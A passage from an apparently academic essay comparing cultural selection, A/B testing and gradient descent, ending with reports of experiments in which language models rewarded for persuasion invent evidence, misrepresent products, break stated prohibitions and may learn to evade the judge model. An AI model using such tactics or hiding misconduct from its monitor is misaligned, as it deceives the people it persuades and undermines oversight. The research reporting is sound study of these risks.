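Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Henrich and Boyd's model, an idea always moves towards the nearer attractor and never crosses to the other. If attraction only makes some changes more likely than others, some ideas will cross, and both attraction and selection will affect the final outcome.

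Both sides are right about their own models. In the headline example, writers turn 30% of plain headlines into gap headlines and 10% of gap headlines into plain ones in every round, so both causes matter. At 3% and 1%, the result is closer to Henrich and Boyd's. If writers never turned one form into the other, a form with any steady advantage would eventually take over a large population. Which model fits headlines depends on how often writers make these changes.

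Henrich and Boyd also showed that a common form can last without either attraction or greater success. Suppose that 20% of the time, learners misread which of two ideas a person holds. If each learner copies one person, an idea held by 80% of the population falls to 68% in the next round and keeps falling towards 50%. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts the idea that seems more common, most of the mistakes cancel out, and when everyone holds the same idea, only about 2% of learners get it wrong. So writers who imitate the most common style could keep it common long after readers have lost interest.

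Another of their models concerns skills, and applies fairly well to sales scripts. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few do better by luck, and the next learners copy them. Average skill rises if the number of learners exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is the typical loss of skill in copying and β measures how much learners' results vary. If α is three times β, 12 learners are enough, and if it is five times β, the group needs 84. Trainees who garble a good script can therefore still improve it over time. However, the model assumes that trainees can tell who is best, which is difficult when each salesperson sees only a few customers a day.

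### Bloodletting and false news

Helena Miton, Nicolas Claidière and Hugo Mercier (2015) applied the theory to bloodletting, a standard treatment in Europe for centuries although it rarely helps and often harms. Anthropological records show that many unrelated cultures also practiced it, in different ways and for different complaints. Europeans may have followed the famous ancient physicians who recommended bloodletting, but that can't explain why these other cultures practiced it, and neither can the treatment's success.

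The researchers then ran transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it to the next. The participants were Americans, whose culture doesn't use bloodletting. Stories about bloodletting survived more retellings than stories about some other common treatments. In one experiment, the original story contained only an accidental cut, but retelling sometimes turned it into a story about bloodletting as a cure. Nobody in the chain had a cure to sell, or any patients whose recovery could have influenced the story. The idea that something bad has to come out of a sick body is probably easy to grasp and remember.

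Alberto Acerbi took a similar approach to online misinformation in 2019. He examined 260 articles from websites known for hoaxes and looked for features that appeal to people generally, such as threats, disgust, sex, gossip and celebrities. Most had some of these features. He concluded that misinformation may spread because it is high-quality in the sense of being psychologically appealing, regardless of whether it is true. Writers can add these features freely to an invented story because, unlike an accurate one, it doesn't have to stay close to what happened.

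Acerbi's study is weaker evidence for attraction than the bloodletting experiments because it shows what the articles contained but not why. Writers may have drifted towards disgusting stories without thinking about it, or they may have noticed that such stories earned more advertising money. Hoaxes are also planned, at least when the writer knows the story is false.

### Functions without copying

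Sperber, the founder of attraction theory, doesn't conclude that things people rebuild rather than copy lack functions, even though Millikan's theory of functions relies on reproduction. He and Origgi pointed out that reproduction need not involve copying, and they apply Millikan's distinction between direct and derived functions to words whose meanings children rebuild.

A rebuilt item can therefore have a direct function if the effects of earlier items help explain why people keep producing that type. For example, children have to work out for themselves what "dog" means, but people keep using the word because it has been useful for talking about dogs.

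Attraction is a bigger problem for this second requirement. In the version of the headline example without clicks, three-quarters of headlines would have a gap even if no reader had ever clicked on one, so getting clicks would not be a direct function of the form. When sites reuse gap headlines 1.2 times as often, clicks explain the increase from 75% to 79%, and getting clicks plausibly becomes a function. But the form would be almost as common without that function, so knowing that a tactic has a function tells us little about how much that function contributed to the tactic's spread.

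Suppose writers enjoy gap headlines and so leave them alone more often than plain ones. Under Garson's theory, things can acquire functions by outlasting their rivals, so the form could have a different function, that of pleasing writers. A gap headline that a writer has just made from a plain one wouldn't have this function, because it hasn't yet outlasted anything.

Origgi and Sperber disagree with Millikan mainly about how people understand each other. Millikan thinks hearers normally just believe what they hear, or want to do what someone tells them to. Origgi and Sperber think hearers first work out what the speaker means and then decide how to respond. In their example, Julia puts a piece of cheesecake in front of Henry and says "Eat!" She may be giving him permission, encouraging him or ordering him, and he can understand her perfectly and still not eat the cake. The imperative reliably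 shows only that the speaker is presenting something as desirable, so Origgi and Sperber take showing this to be its direct function.

By the same reasoning, the function of "Here's why" as an English phrase is to show that an explanation follows. Nearly every reader understands this, though very few click.

Origgi and Sperber add that people who believed everything they understood would be easy to deceive, and that checking what others say is part of what makes communication worthwhile. Checking protects readers from false headlines better than from curiosity gaps, because someone who doubts that doctors are warning everyone about a fruit may click on the headline to check.

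*Seedless Grapes* (Sperber, 2007) examines how one thing can have several kinds of function at once. Sperber writes that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions. The sweet flesh of a wild grape gets animals to eat the fruit and scatter the seeds. A seedless vine has no seeds to scatter, but growers plant cuttings from it because people like the fruit. The sweetness therefore still helps the vine multiply, and it also serves the growers' purposes. A gap headline could similarly result from a writer's taste, earlier clicks and an editor's plan for that particular story, and there would be no reason to pick one of these as the real explanation.

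Attraction also makes it harder to decide what counts as manipulation. Writers and readers have similar minds, so a form that writers drift towards because it grips them will often grip readers too. A site could fill up with headlines that exploit readers' curiosity even though the effect on readers never influenced anyone's choice. Pepp and her colleagues hold that a manipulative feature must occur partly because it tends to bypass people's reasoning. It is unclear whether a form meets this condition if it occurs because it bypassed the writers' own reasoning.

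### Telling attraction from selection

If nobody edits the headlines during an A/B test, rewriting can't affect the result, so the test isolates success. In a transmission chain, each text goes to exactly one person, so no text can spread by being passed on more often than another, and any trend comes from the changes people make.

A publisher could use both methods. It could give writers 100 plain headlines and 100 gap headlines and ask them to adapt each for another site, without showing them click data or telling them the study's purpose. If the true rewriting rates are 30% and 10%, a study of this size would nearly always detect the difference. The publisher could then use the two rates to predict how common gap headlines would become without selection, and compare that with how common they are on its sites.

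If the actual share is much higher than predicted, selection may explain the excess, especially if gap headlines also win tests. But writers at other sites may never hear of one site's test results, even if a form wins every test there.

If the style of untested headlines drifts in the same direction as that of tested ones, writers' own tendencies are a likely cause, although the writers may also be imitating winning headlines from other sites. If selection had kept a publisher's share of gap headlines at 95% where attraction alone would produce 75%, that share should slowly decline after the publisher stops testing and its editors no longer see the clicks.

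*Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2019) finds that faithful copying and changes in a consistent direction can both help keep a form stable, but can leave different traces in historical records. For example, salespeople who rebuild a script from memory will probably lose the odd details that would reveal copying. If many companies make the same pitch in different words, they may have arrived at it independently or rebuilt it from a common source.

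### Texts passed between language models

In 2023, Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield also ran transmission chains with a language model, having it retell stories from earlier experiments with people. Like people, the model was more likely to keep negative information, threats, social information and details that fit gender stereotypes than other content.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Jérémy Perez and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts along chains and tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts became. Small changes in single texts added up over the chain, and texts moved towards attractors that depended on the model and its instructions. Attraction was stronger with open-ended instructions than with narrow tasks, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

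Each text in such a chain has one successor, so selection among the texts can't explain the trend. The models' training may still have involved a kind of selection, and may be why they change texts as they do. A model's tendencies could affect headlines more than any single journalist's, because hundreds of sites can use the same model to adapt stories. If it added a curiosity gap to 30% of plain headlines and removed one from 10% of the others, the share of headlines with a curiosity gap would drift towards 75% on all of those sites, even if their editors never looked at a click count.

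## How gradient descent differs from A/B testing

A language model's headline-writing habits come from its training. Training resembles an A/B test in that variants get scores, and the scores determine what happens next. The four cannabis headlines from Upworthy's archive show how the two differ.

### One test and one training step

The headlines had click-through rates of 0.94%, 0.79%, 0.60% and 0.58%, so an editor who went by clicks would keep only the first.

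Suppose instead that a language model had written all four headlines for the same prompt, and that a training program used the click rates as rewards. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each output relative to the others in its group. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.73% and the standard deviation is 0.15 percentage points, so the headlines get scores of +1.4, +0.4, −0.9 and −1.0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the first two headlines more likely and the last two less likely.

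After that, the four texts can be discarded. Unlike an A/B test, which selects a headline to keep, a training step changes the model, which may never write any of those headlines again. Training can also reinforce several headlines by different amounts, so the second headline becomes slightly more likely even though it would have lost the A/B test.

Developers usually limit how far training can change a model. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses a version of GRPO that limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version, partly to keep its language fluent. The closest equivalent in A/B testing is an editor who refuses to publish a winning variant because it doesn't sound like the site.

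Training a model on clicks doesn't require showing each new text to readers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used clicks on older advertisements to train AdLlama, a model that suggests variations of advertisers' texts. Advertisers had already tried several texts with the same picture, so the researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate. They used the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, to score how well a text would do. AdLlama then wrote new advertisements, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring texts more likely. The researchers also had to penalize length, because the model tended to write too much.

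Meta had used earlier tests of ad texts to train AdLlama, and it then ran an A/B test on the model itself. For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers got suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.03).

### The replicator equation

The likeness between selection and training is partly mathematical. Biologists and game theorists describe selection among competing types with the replicator equation. If wᵢ is the share of type i, rᵢ its payoff and r̄ the average payoff across all types, then

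dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A type's share grows if the type does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. The change is also proportional to the type's current share.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyze a simplified model that chooses among several fixed ways of responding. Each has an adjustable number ηᵢ, called a logit, and the model picks response i with probability wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σⱼ e^ηⱼ. Training raises the average reward r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ by following its slope with respect to each logit. This is the policy gradient, and it works out as

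dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The right side is the same as in the replicator equation, but here it gives the change in a logit, not in a share. A change in the logits changes the shares by

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(dηᵢ/dt − Σⱼ wⱼ dηⱼ/dt)

so under the plain policy gradient a response's share enters twice, which slows down anything rare.

The natural gradient removes this effect. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, not by how much the logits change. Technically, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix called the Fisher information, F = diag(w) − wwᵀ. Multiplying F by the list of payoffs gives wᵢrᵢ − wᵢr̄ for each response, which is exactly the policy gradient. Undoing F therefore leaves the payoffs themselves, apart from a constant that can be added to every logit without changing any probability. The rule becomes dηᵢ/dt = rᵢ, and putting this into the formula for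 the shares gives

dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

which is the replicator equation.

### A good tactic that starts out rare

Suppose a model uses tactic A 90% of the time and tactic B 10% of the time, with payoffs of 1 and 2. The average payoff is 1.1. In one step of size 1, the plain policy gradient changes A's logit by 0.9 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.09 and B's by 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = +0.09. The odds of B against A rise from 1/9 to e^0.18/9, or 0.133, so B's share rises from 0.1 to about 0.117. The natural gradient raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 2, so the odds rise to e/9, or 0.302, and B's share rises to about 0.232.

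The gap widens quickly if B starts out rarer.

| B's share at the start | Steps until B passes 50%, plain policy gradient | Steps until B passes 50%, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 3 |
| 1% | 56 | 5 |
| 0.1% | about 510 | 7 |

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that because of the same slowness, the plain method adapts poorly when conditions change. In one example, a learner tries to match an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, the learner has nearly stopped playing tails and takes a long time to return to it. Adding a third option that always loses makes the delay much worse. A model trained this way could keep using a headline style after readers had tired of it, because the alternatives had become too rare to recover quickly.

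The example ignores sampling. A real training program uses only the outputs the model produces, and if the model uses a tactic 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight outputs won't contain it. GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the standard deviation. If one output in eight gets a reward of 2 and the others get 1, GRPO gives the first +2.6 and each of the others only −0.4. But no method of this kind can reward a tactic that the model never tries, whereas a human writer can think of a new one and test it right away.

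### Random changes and calculated ones

Gradient descent calculates the direction of every change, whereas evolution cannot calculate which mutation would help. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under some conditions, this difference affects the path and pace of change more than the end result.

One training method adds a small random number to each parameter of a single neural network and keeps the change if the error doesn't increase. If the error does increase, the method keeps the change with a probability that falls as the increase grows, though the strictest version always rejects it. A company that changes one detail of its website at a time, and keeps each change only if sales hold up, follows much the same procedure.

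When the random changes are small enough, the network moves as it would under gradient descent, plus some noise. With x for the parameters, U for the error, σ for the typical size of a random change and β for how strictly the procedure rejects increases, the average movement is

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U

where ∇U is the slope of the error. The strictest version also follows the slope downhill, but at a speed that doesn't depend on how steep it is. Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 7,489 parameters. When they averaged many randomly mutated copies, they got essentially the same network that gradient descent produced.

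The proof assumes that each change is small and that the error depends only on the parameters. Headline tests meet neither condition, because adding a swearword is a large change to a headline and luck affects every click count. The proof also doesn't cover populations whose members exchange parts. It therefore connects gradient descent to an idealized form of trial and error that real A/B tests only roughly resemble.

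Even where the result holds, almost all of the random method's movement is wasted. According to the formulas for the strictest version, an average step moves a network with N parameters about 0.4σ downhill, while its random movement is about σ√(N/2). With 7,489 parameters, the downhill movement is less than 1% of the total. For AdLlama, which has about 7 billion parameters, it would be about one part in 150,000.

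Reinforcement learning still involves trial and error. The program has the model try several headlines, gets a score for each, and calculates only how to make the better ones more likely, not how readers will react to them. Writers' guesses guide the variation in A/B tests, and a guess may include a reason, such as that readers will worry about their health. The gradient contains no reasons, so a developer who looks at it learns that a change raises the score but not whether it does so by misleading someone.

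### Whether anything competes

A headline test compares several headlines, while training usually involves one model. Pietsch (2026) uses this point in *Words as Difference Makers* against philosophers who liken training to proposing and rejecting hypotheses. Gradient descent only slightly alters a model in response to new data and doesn't discard it.

The biologist Steven Frank thinks that selection and training nevertheless share a structure. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a general formula for both:

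Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the parameters of a model or the average traits of a population, and f is the slope of performance with respect to θ. M determines how far a given slope moves θ in each direction, b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise.

In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits. If every animal in a population has legs of the same length, selection can't change leg length, however useful longer legs would be. In plain gradient descent, M is a constant that an engineer chooses, so a single model can move in any direction without a population that already varies in that direction. Frank treats these as two ends of a spectrum, with stochastic gradient descent, which averages the slopes from a batch of examples, in between as a "quasi-population" method. The Adam algorithm also draws on the model's earlier states, which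 serve as a kind of population spread over time.

Frank says the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". It is a way of writing down change, so training's fit to it can't show that training is a form of selection. In the Price equation, from which he derives the law, the size of the selection term depends on what we count. If we count models and there is only one, that term is zero and all the change comes from altering the model, as when writers rewrite the headlines they copy. If we count the tactics that the model uses, some become more common because they earn more, and the selection term is not zero.

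Counting tactics rather than parameters makes more sense when the subject is manipulation, because readers see a model's outputs and never its parameters. The tactics compete in the sense that their probabilities add up to 100%, so one can become more likely only if others become less likely. It is debatable, though, whether probability is the kind of common resource that Garson's theory of functions requires.

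This competition can also eliminate the variation it depends on. If all eight outputs earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the program can't learn anything from the scores. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* addresses this by using the majority answer for selection and adding a reward for novelty to maintain variation.

Many A/B tests have no large population of rivals and only compare one new page with the current one. Companies also test whole models against each other, as Meta did with AdLlama. So gradient descent and A/B testing can't be cleanly separated by whether they select from a population of rivals or adjust a single individual.

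### Bandits and bred web pages

Some ways of testing headlines and pages are closer to training than an ordinary A/B test is. A bandit algorithm, for example, shifts visitors towards the better-performing version while the test is still running.

*A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes Yahoo's normal practice of splitting readers equally among the headlines for an hour and then showing everyone the winner. About 24% of an article's views fell within that hour, so many readers saw losing headlines. The winner's click rate also differed by 12% on average between the test and the period after it.

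In the bandit version, the program keeps a range of plausible click rates for each headline. For every visitor, it draws a random value from each range and shows the headline with the highest value. A headline with few views has a wide range, so it still gets shown sometimes. The program updates the ranges every five minutes and gradually shows the headline that appears to be winning to more visitors. In simulations, this produced 3.69% more clicks than the one-hour test. The simulations gave each headline a fixed click rate, so they don't show how well the method works when readers' tastes change during the day.

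A bandit changes the shares of existing headlines, as the replicator equation does, but editors still write every headline. Evolutionary algorithms also create new variants. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes a commercial system called Ascend. For a site that connects people with online education programs, designers listed nine elements of a search form, such as colors and button texts, with two to nine options each, which allowed 381,024 designs. Ascend started with 37 designs that each differed from the existing one in a single element. It showed them to visitors, kept the better ones, combined their elements and occasionally changed an element at random.

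Over 60 days and about 599,000 visits, Ascend tested 111 designs, or 0.03% of the possible designs. In a follow-up A/B test, the best one got 43.5% more visitors to take the desired action. It had a bright background and a white button with black text. The combination mattered because the background had to stand out from a blue banner without competing with it.

Miikkulainen (2020) recalls in *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* that Ascend produced neon-colored designs so often that the designers nicknamed it "the ugly widget generator". Human designers would probably not have made such pages, though bright colors are not obviously manipulative.

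| Method | What varies | Who makes the variants | What is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | A few finished texts or pages | People | The winner |
| Bandit | A few finished texts or pages | People | All of them at first, in changing shares |
| Ascend | Combinations of listed elements | A program, from parts that people made | The better designs of each generation |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's outputs | The model | A slightly altered model |

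Miikkulainen argues that gradient descent, reinforcement learning and human designers all climb a hill from a single starting point and can get stuck on a low one, while a population explores several hills and combines what it finds. By this standard, A/B testing is like gradient descent, and Miikkulainen and colleagues call each improvement in an A/B testing program one step of hill climbing. Searching from many points instead of one may affect how good a page gets, but it has little bearing on whether the page misleads anyone, since Ascend's population search and an ordinary A/B test can both use the same sign-up rate as their score.

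### Shared parameters

If a "Here's why" headline wins an A/B test for a story about coffee, headlines about trains don't change until somebody copies the phrasing. When gradient descent changes how a model writes headlines about coffee, it can also change the model's headlines about trains, because the same parameters produce both.

The mathematics of a model's last layer shows how. The layer holds a set of weights for each word, and it computes a word's logit by multiplying these weights by a list of numbers h that represents the text so far. According to *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), one training step changes the weights in proportion to

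α(e − π)hᵀ

where e marks the word the model chose, π lists the current probabilities of all words, and α is positive if the output did better than average. In another context, represented by h′, the same step changes the logits in proportion to α(e − π)(h · h′). The product h · h′ is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly, so a reward for withholding the point of a coffee story will probably also encourage withholding in a train story. If the product is zero, this layer carries nothing over, and if it is negative, the other context moves the opposite way. The layers below also change, which makes the overall effect harder to predict.

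To show how badly such predictions can fail, Barzdukas and colleagues first trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled "A" and refuses the same questions labelled "B", while Bob does the opposite. At this point the model played each character about half the time and got 40% of the questions right under either label. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to questions labelled "A". The model came to play Alice almost all the time, and its accuracy rose to 63% on questions labelled "A" and fell to zero on the same questions labelled "B". A model 27 times as large showed the same pattern.

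The researchers designed the model to fail in this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects. It does show that training a model on scores for one kind of task can change its behavior on another kind that nobody scored. An A/B test can't do this, because its winning variant can do harm elsewhere only if somebody puts it there.

### A tactic for each listener

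A headline is the same for everyone who sees it, so it wins an A/B test by doing well on average, whereas a model can adapt its approach to each person using the information it has about them.

Suppose half of a shop's customers respond to worry and half to flattery. A line that provokes worry persuades 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, and a flattering line does the reverse. Each line persuades 6% of customers overall, so an A/B test between them ends in a tie. A model that could tell the two groups apart and choose the line to match would persuade 10%. If it classified only three-quarters of customers correctly, it would still persuade 8%. A reward for sales would therefore favor any behavior that helps the model detect what each customer is susceptible to.

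Adapting to each customer isn't manipulative in itself. A good teacher adapts to each student, and a model might use the same skill to notice that someone has misunderstood a price. But if pressure works better than explanation on some people, rewarding the model for sales will encourage it to pressure exactly those people. In an A/B test, a fixed line that pressures everyone would also put off the customers it doesn't suit, making it less likely to win.

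Adapting to an audience doesn't require gradient descent. Salespeople have always done it, and Miikkulainen and colleagues proposed evolving a neural network that would choose a page design for each visitor from information such as location, device and history with the site. Some trained models don't adapt to their audience. AdLlama works from the advertiser's original text and doesn't interact with the people who will see the advertisement. A chatbot has more information about its audience, since its users tell it about themselves and respond to what it writes.

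### Tactics learned from existing text

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict missing words in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Pietsch explains that the model's error is smaller when it gave a higher probability to the word that actually appeared. Nothing in this process measures a text's effect on readers. If 3% of the collection's headlines about price rises end in "Here's why", the model reduces its error by giving that ending a probability of about 3% after similar openings, whether or not those headlines get clicks.

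The text a model is trained on includes headlines and sales lines that survived cultural selection. The model can therefore learn to produce a countdown, a guilt trip or a curiosity gap before anyone has rewarded it for persuading people. Someone originally planned some of those tactics, even if no one who trains the model plans to use them.

Which tactics reinforcement learning strengthens depends partly on how common each one was after pretraining. Under the plain policy gradient, a better tactic takes far longer to become dominant if it starts out rare. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two responses tie for the highest reward, this method increases the ratio between them in favor of whichever was more common at first, while the natural gradient keeps the ratio the same. So if an honest line and a trick sell equally well, training with the plain policy gradient could widen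 the lead of whichever was more frequent in the pretraining data.

The human writers who produce headlines for A/B tests have also read thousands of headlines, and that reading makes some tactics come to mind more easily than others. Still, a writer can reject a familiar trick as beneath the site's standards before it enters a test. A model's developers can do something similar through instructions or penalties, but only for tricks they have thought of.

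### Who reads the variants

A person wrote every headline that Upworthy tested, so someone had at least one chance to notice if it was misleading. Ascend combined parts that people had written, but nobody wrote the combinations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the variants, and a program can score them without anyone looking at them.

Even small experiments produce too many answers to read casually. To turn their model into Alice, Barzdukas and colleagues set the training program to generate eight answers to each of 32 questions per step, for up to 500 steps. That makes up to 128,000 answers, nearly as many as the tested versions in Upworthy's whole archive.

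Developers can store these outputs and read a sample, which no one could do with door-to-door salesmen's pitches. A sample of a few hundred would probably reveal a trick that the model uses in one output out of twenty, but could easily miss one that it uses only on people who mention that they are lonely. With AdLlama, advertisers see the suggestions and decide which to use, but each of them reads texts for a single business and would have trouble noticing a pattern across thousands.

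### Which differences matter for manipulation

Suppose Meta had trained AdLlama with the same reward model, but by making small random changes to its parameters and keeping only those that didn't lower the score. Under the conditions Whitelam and colleagues describe, the model would on average have ended up with the same parameters, though training would have taken impractically long, so its advertisements would be no more or less misleading than they are now.

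If someone used the policy gradient to adjust only the probability of showing each of Upworthy's four cannabis headlines, the program would gradually show the headline with the most clicks to more readers, much as Yahoo's bandit does. It would end up with the same headline that an ordinary A/B test would have picked, so the result would be no more manipulative.

Calculating the direction of change and adjusting one model instead of comparing many therefore mainly make the process faster. At that speed, a trick that took a trade decades to work out could appear within days, before any customer has complained. But the larger differences come from replacing a fixed text with a model. Scoring can then reward different pressure on different people, and its effects can spread to subjects that nobody scored. Pretraining influences which tricks appear first, and people are less likely to notice them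 because so much of the output goes unread.

These differences also change how an investigator checks for manipulation. To find out whether a winning headline misleads people, an investigator can show it to readers and ask what they expect from the article. A trained model has no single winning text, so the investigator would have to test the model with many kinds of people, including those who are easiest to pressure, and on topics that were not part of its training.

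## Experiments in which training selects manipulative behaviour in language models

Several research groups have rewarded language models for winning people over and then checked whether the models became less honest. They usually did, but how much depended on what the reward measured and who played the audience.

### Customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three simulated tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of twenty characters chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played every character, working from short biographies.

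The simpler of the two training methods resembles an A/B test followed by copying. The researchers kept whichever of two versions most characters preferred and used gradient descent to make the model more likely to write similar texts. The second method also trained the model to predict what the characters had thought of both versions. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

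A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged 1,024 new texts per task. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive practices, and speeches and posts for numbers that weren't in the source. The table shows results for the second method. Each trained model competed against its untrained version, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Texts with misconduct before | Texts with misconduct after |
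|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou mostly report relative changes, which sound larger than the changes in the underlying counts. After training, Qwen invented numbers in about 49 social media posts, up from about 17. This 189% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose by 14%, from about 23 to 27, which could easily be due to chance. On social media, Llama invented fewer numbers after training, although its posts won more often.

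The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

Deception can't explain much of Llama's improvement in sales. Training added about three misleading pitches per thousand. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points Llama gained. Either most of the improvement was honest, or it came from exaggeration too mild for the judge to flag. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case's "high-quality materials" when the untrained model had made no claim about materials. Another specified silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

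El and Zou also tested the trained Llama model's pitches on people. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants said its description would make them more likely to buy the product than the untrained model's. This is close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The result shows that training also made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that deception was the reason. The participants bought nothing, so the test could not measure whether the product would have disappointed them.

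The rise in misconduct also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience of characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models still won more contests. Misrepresentation and populist language rose by almost a fifth on average, but invented numbers in campaign speeches did not increase overall.

### A reward for changing a juror's mind

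*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the reward matters. The study used 1,221 criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey court (1674 to 1913). Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were relatively easy to spot.

A small model (Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters) played a prosecutor and sent three messages to a juror, played by a larger model. After each message, the juror estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final estimate minus its initial one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The prosecutor's instructions required honesty about what it presented, but dishonesty didn't reduce the reward.

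The smaller prosecutor initially raised a stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 49 percentage points, from a starting point of 10%. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points, out of a possible 90. Over the same period, the prosecutor went from inventing about one detail per trial to more than six. In one case, the trained prosecutor cited a pub's surveillance video, which could not have existed because the trial records end in 1913.

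The model also invented more in two settings where it had received no training, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice. This is to be expected, since the model uses the same parameters in every setting.

### Why the prosecutor invented evidence

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 conversations to find which strategies were associated with a higher final belief in the juror, adjusting for the model, the instructions and the strength of the case. Distorting real evidence, inventing facts and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, as was logical argument. Training rewarded all of them alike, so it could strengthen whichever was easiest for the model.

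The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal was always true. This made inventing evidence especially effective, because an invented note could persuade the juror as well as a real one. A human juror would probably have asked to see the surveillance video.

Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers showed the models their own inventions and asked whether each was an accurate fact about the case, later versions of a model accepted the same false claims more often than earlier versions did. They also made more mistakes when asked during the trial than when asked separately. Training for persuasion seems to have made the models worse at identifying what was in the evidence.

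The study counts 11 strategies as misaligned, including threats, false promises and pretending to speak for the court. It counts 31 as acceptable, including time pressure, appeals to guilt and the foot-in-the-door technique. A model that switched from inventing evidence to making jurors feel guilty would therefore score as less misaligned, though many people would still call it manipulative.

### Changing the reward

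At first, telling the models which strategies were forbidden reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Training them beforehand on clean examples reduced the number further. But when the researchers then rewarded only belief change, the forbidden strategies soon returned. Some models listed the prohibitions in their written reasoning and then broke them in the message that followed.

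The researchers also taught models to recognize invented claims. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but kept using about as many misaligned strategies as before.

A penalty in the reward worked much better. For each type of misaligned strategy that a judge model found in a trial, the program subtracted 0.3 from the reward. The prosecutor earned the same amount by raising the juror's belief by 30 percentage points. The table compares the results with those from rewarding belief change alone, with percentages for the smaller model first.

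| Training | Change in misaligned strategies per trial | Change in how far the juror's belief moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief change only | Up by more than 25% for both | +76% and +132% |
| Penalty and a list of forbidden strategies | −57% and −55% | +27% and +26% |
| The same, after training on clean examples from a stronger model | −72% and −61% | +31% and +49% |

Both versions with a penalty made the models more persuasive and better behaved than they were at the start. The clean examples came from GPT-5.4 mini and probably helped by showing the small models honest arguments they would rarely have produced on their own. Clean examples written by the small models themselves gave little lasting advantage.

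The models trained with a penalty for dishonesty improved much less at persuasion than those trained without one, so a developer who cares only about sales would have a reason to leave the penalty out.

The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortion, possibly in part because it counted each type of strategy only once per trial. After inventing one fact, a model could invent more in the same trial without further penalty.

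The models may also have learned to hide misconduct from the judge, which both supplied the penalty and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards. Human reviewers checked 30 conversations, some from models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts. That makes large-scale evasion unlikely, though the sample is small.

### Persuading real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects on people of training language models to persuade. Across three experiments, language models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults about political issues. Another model then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations.

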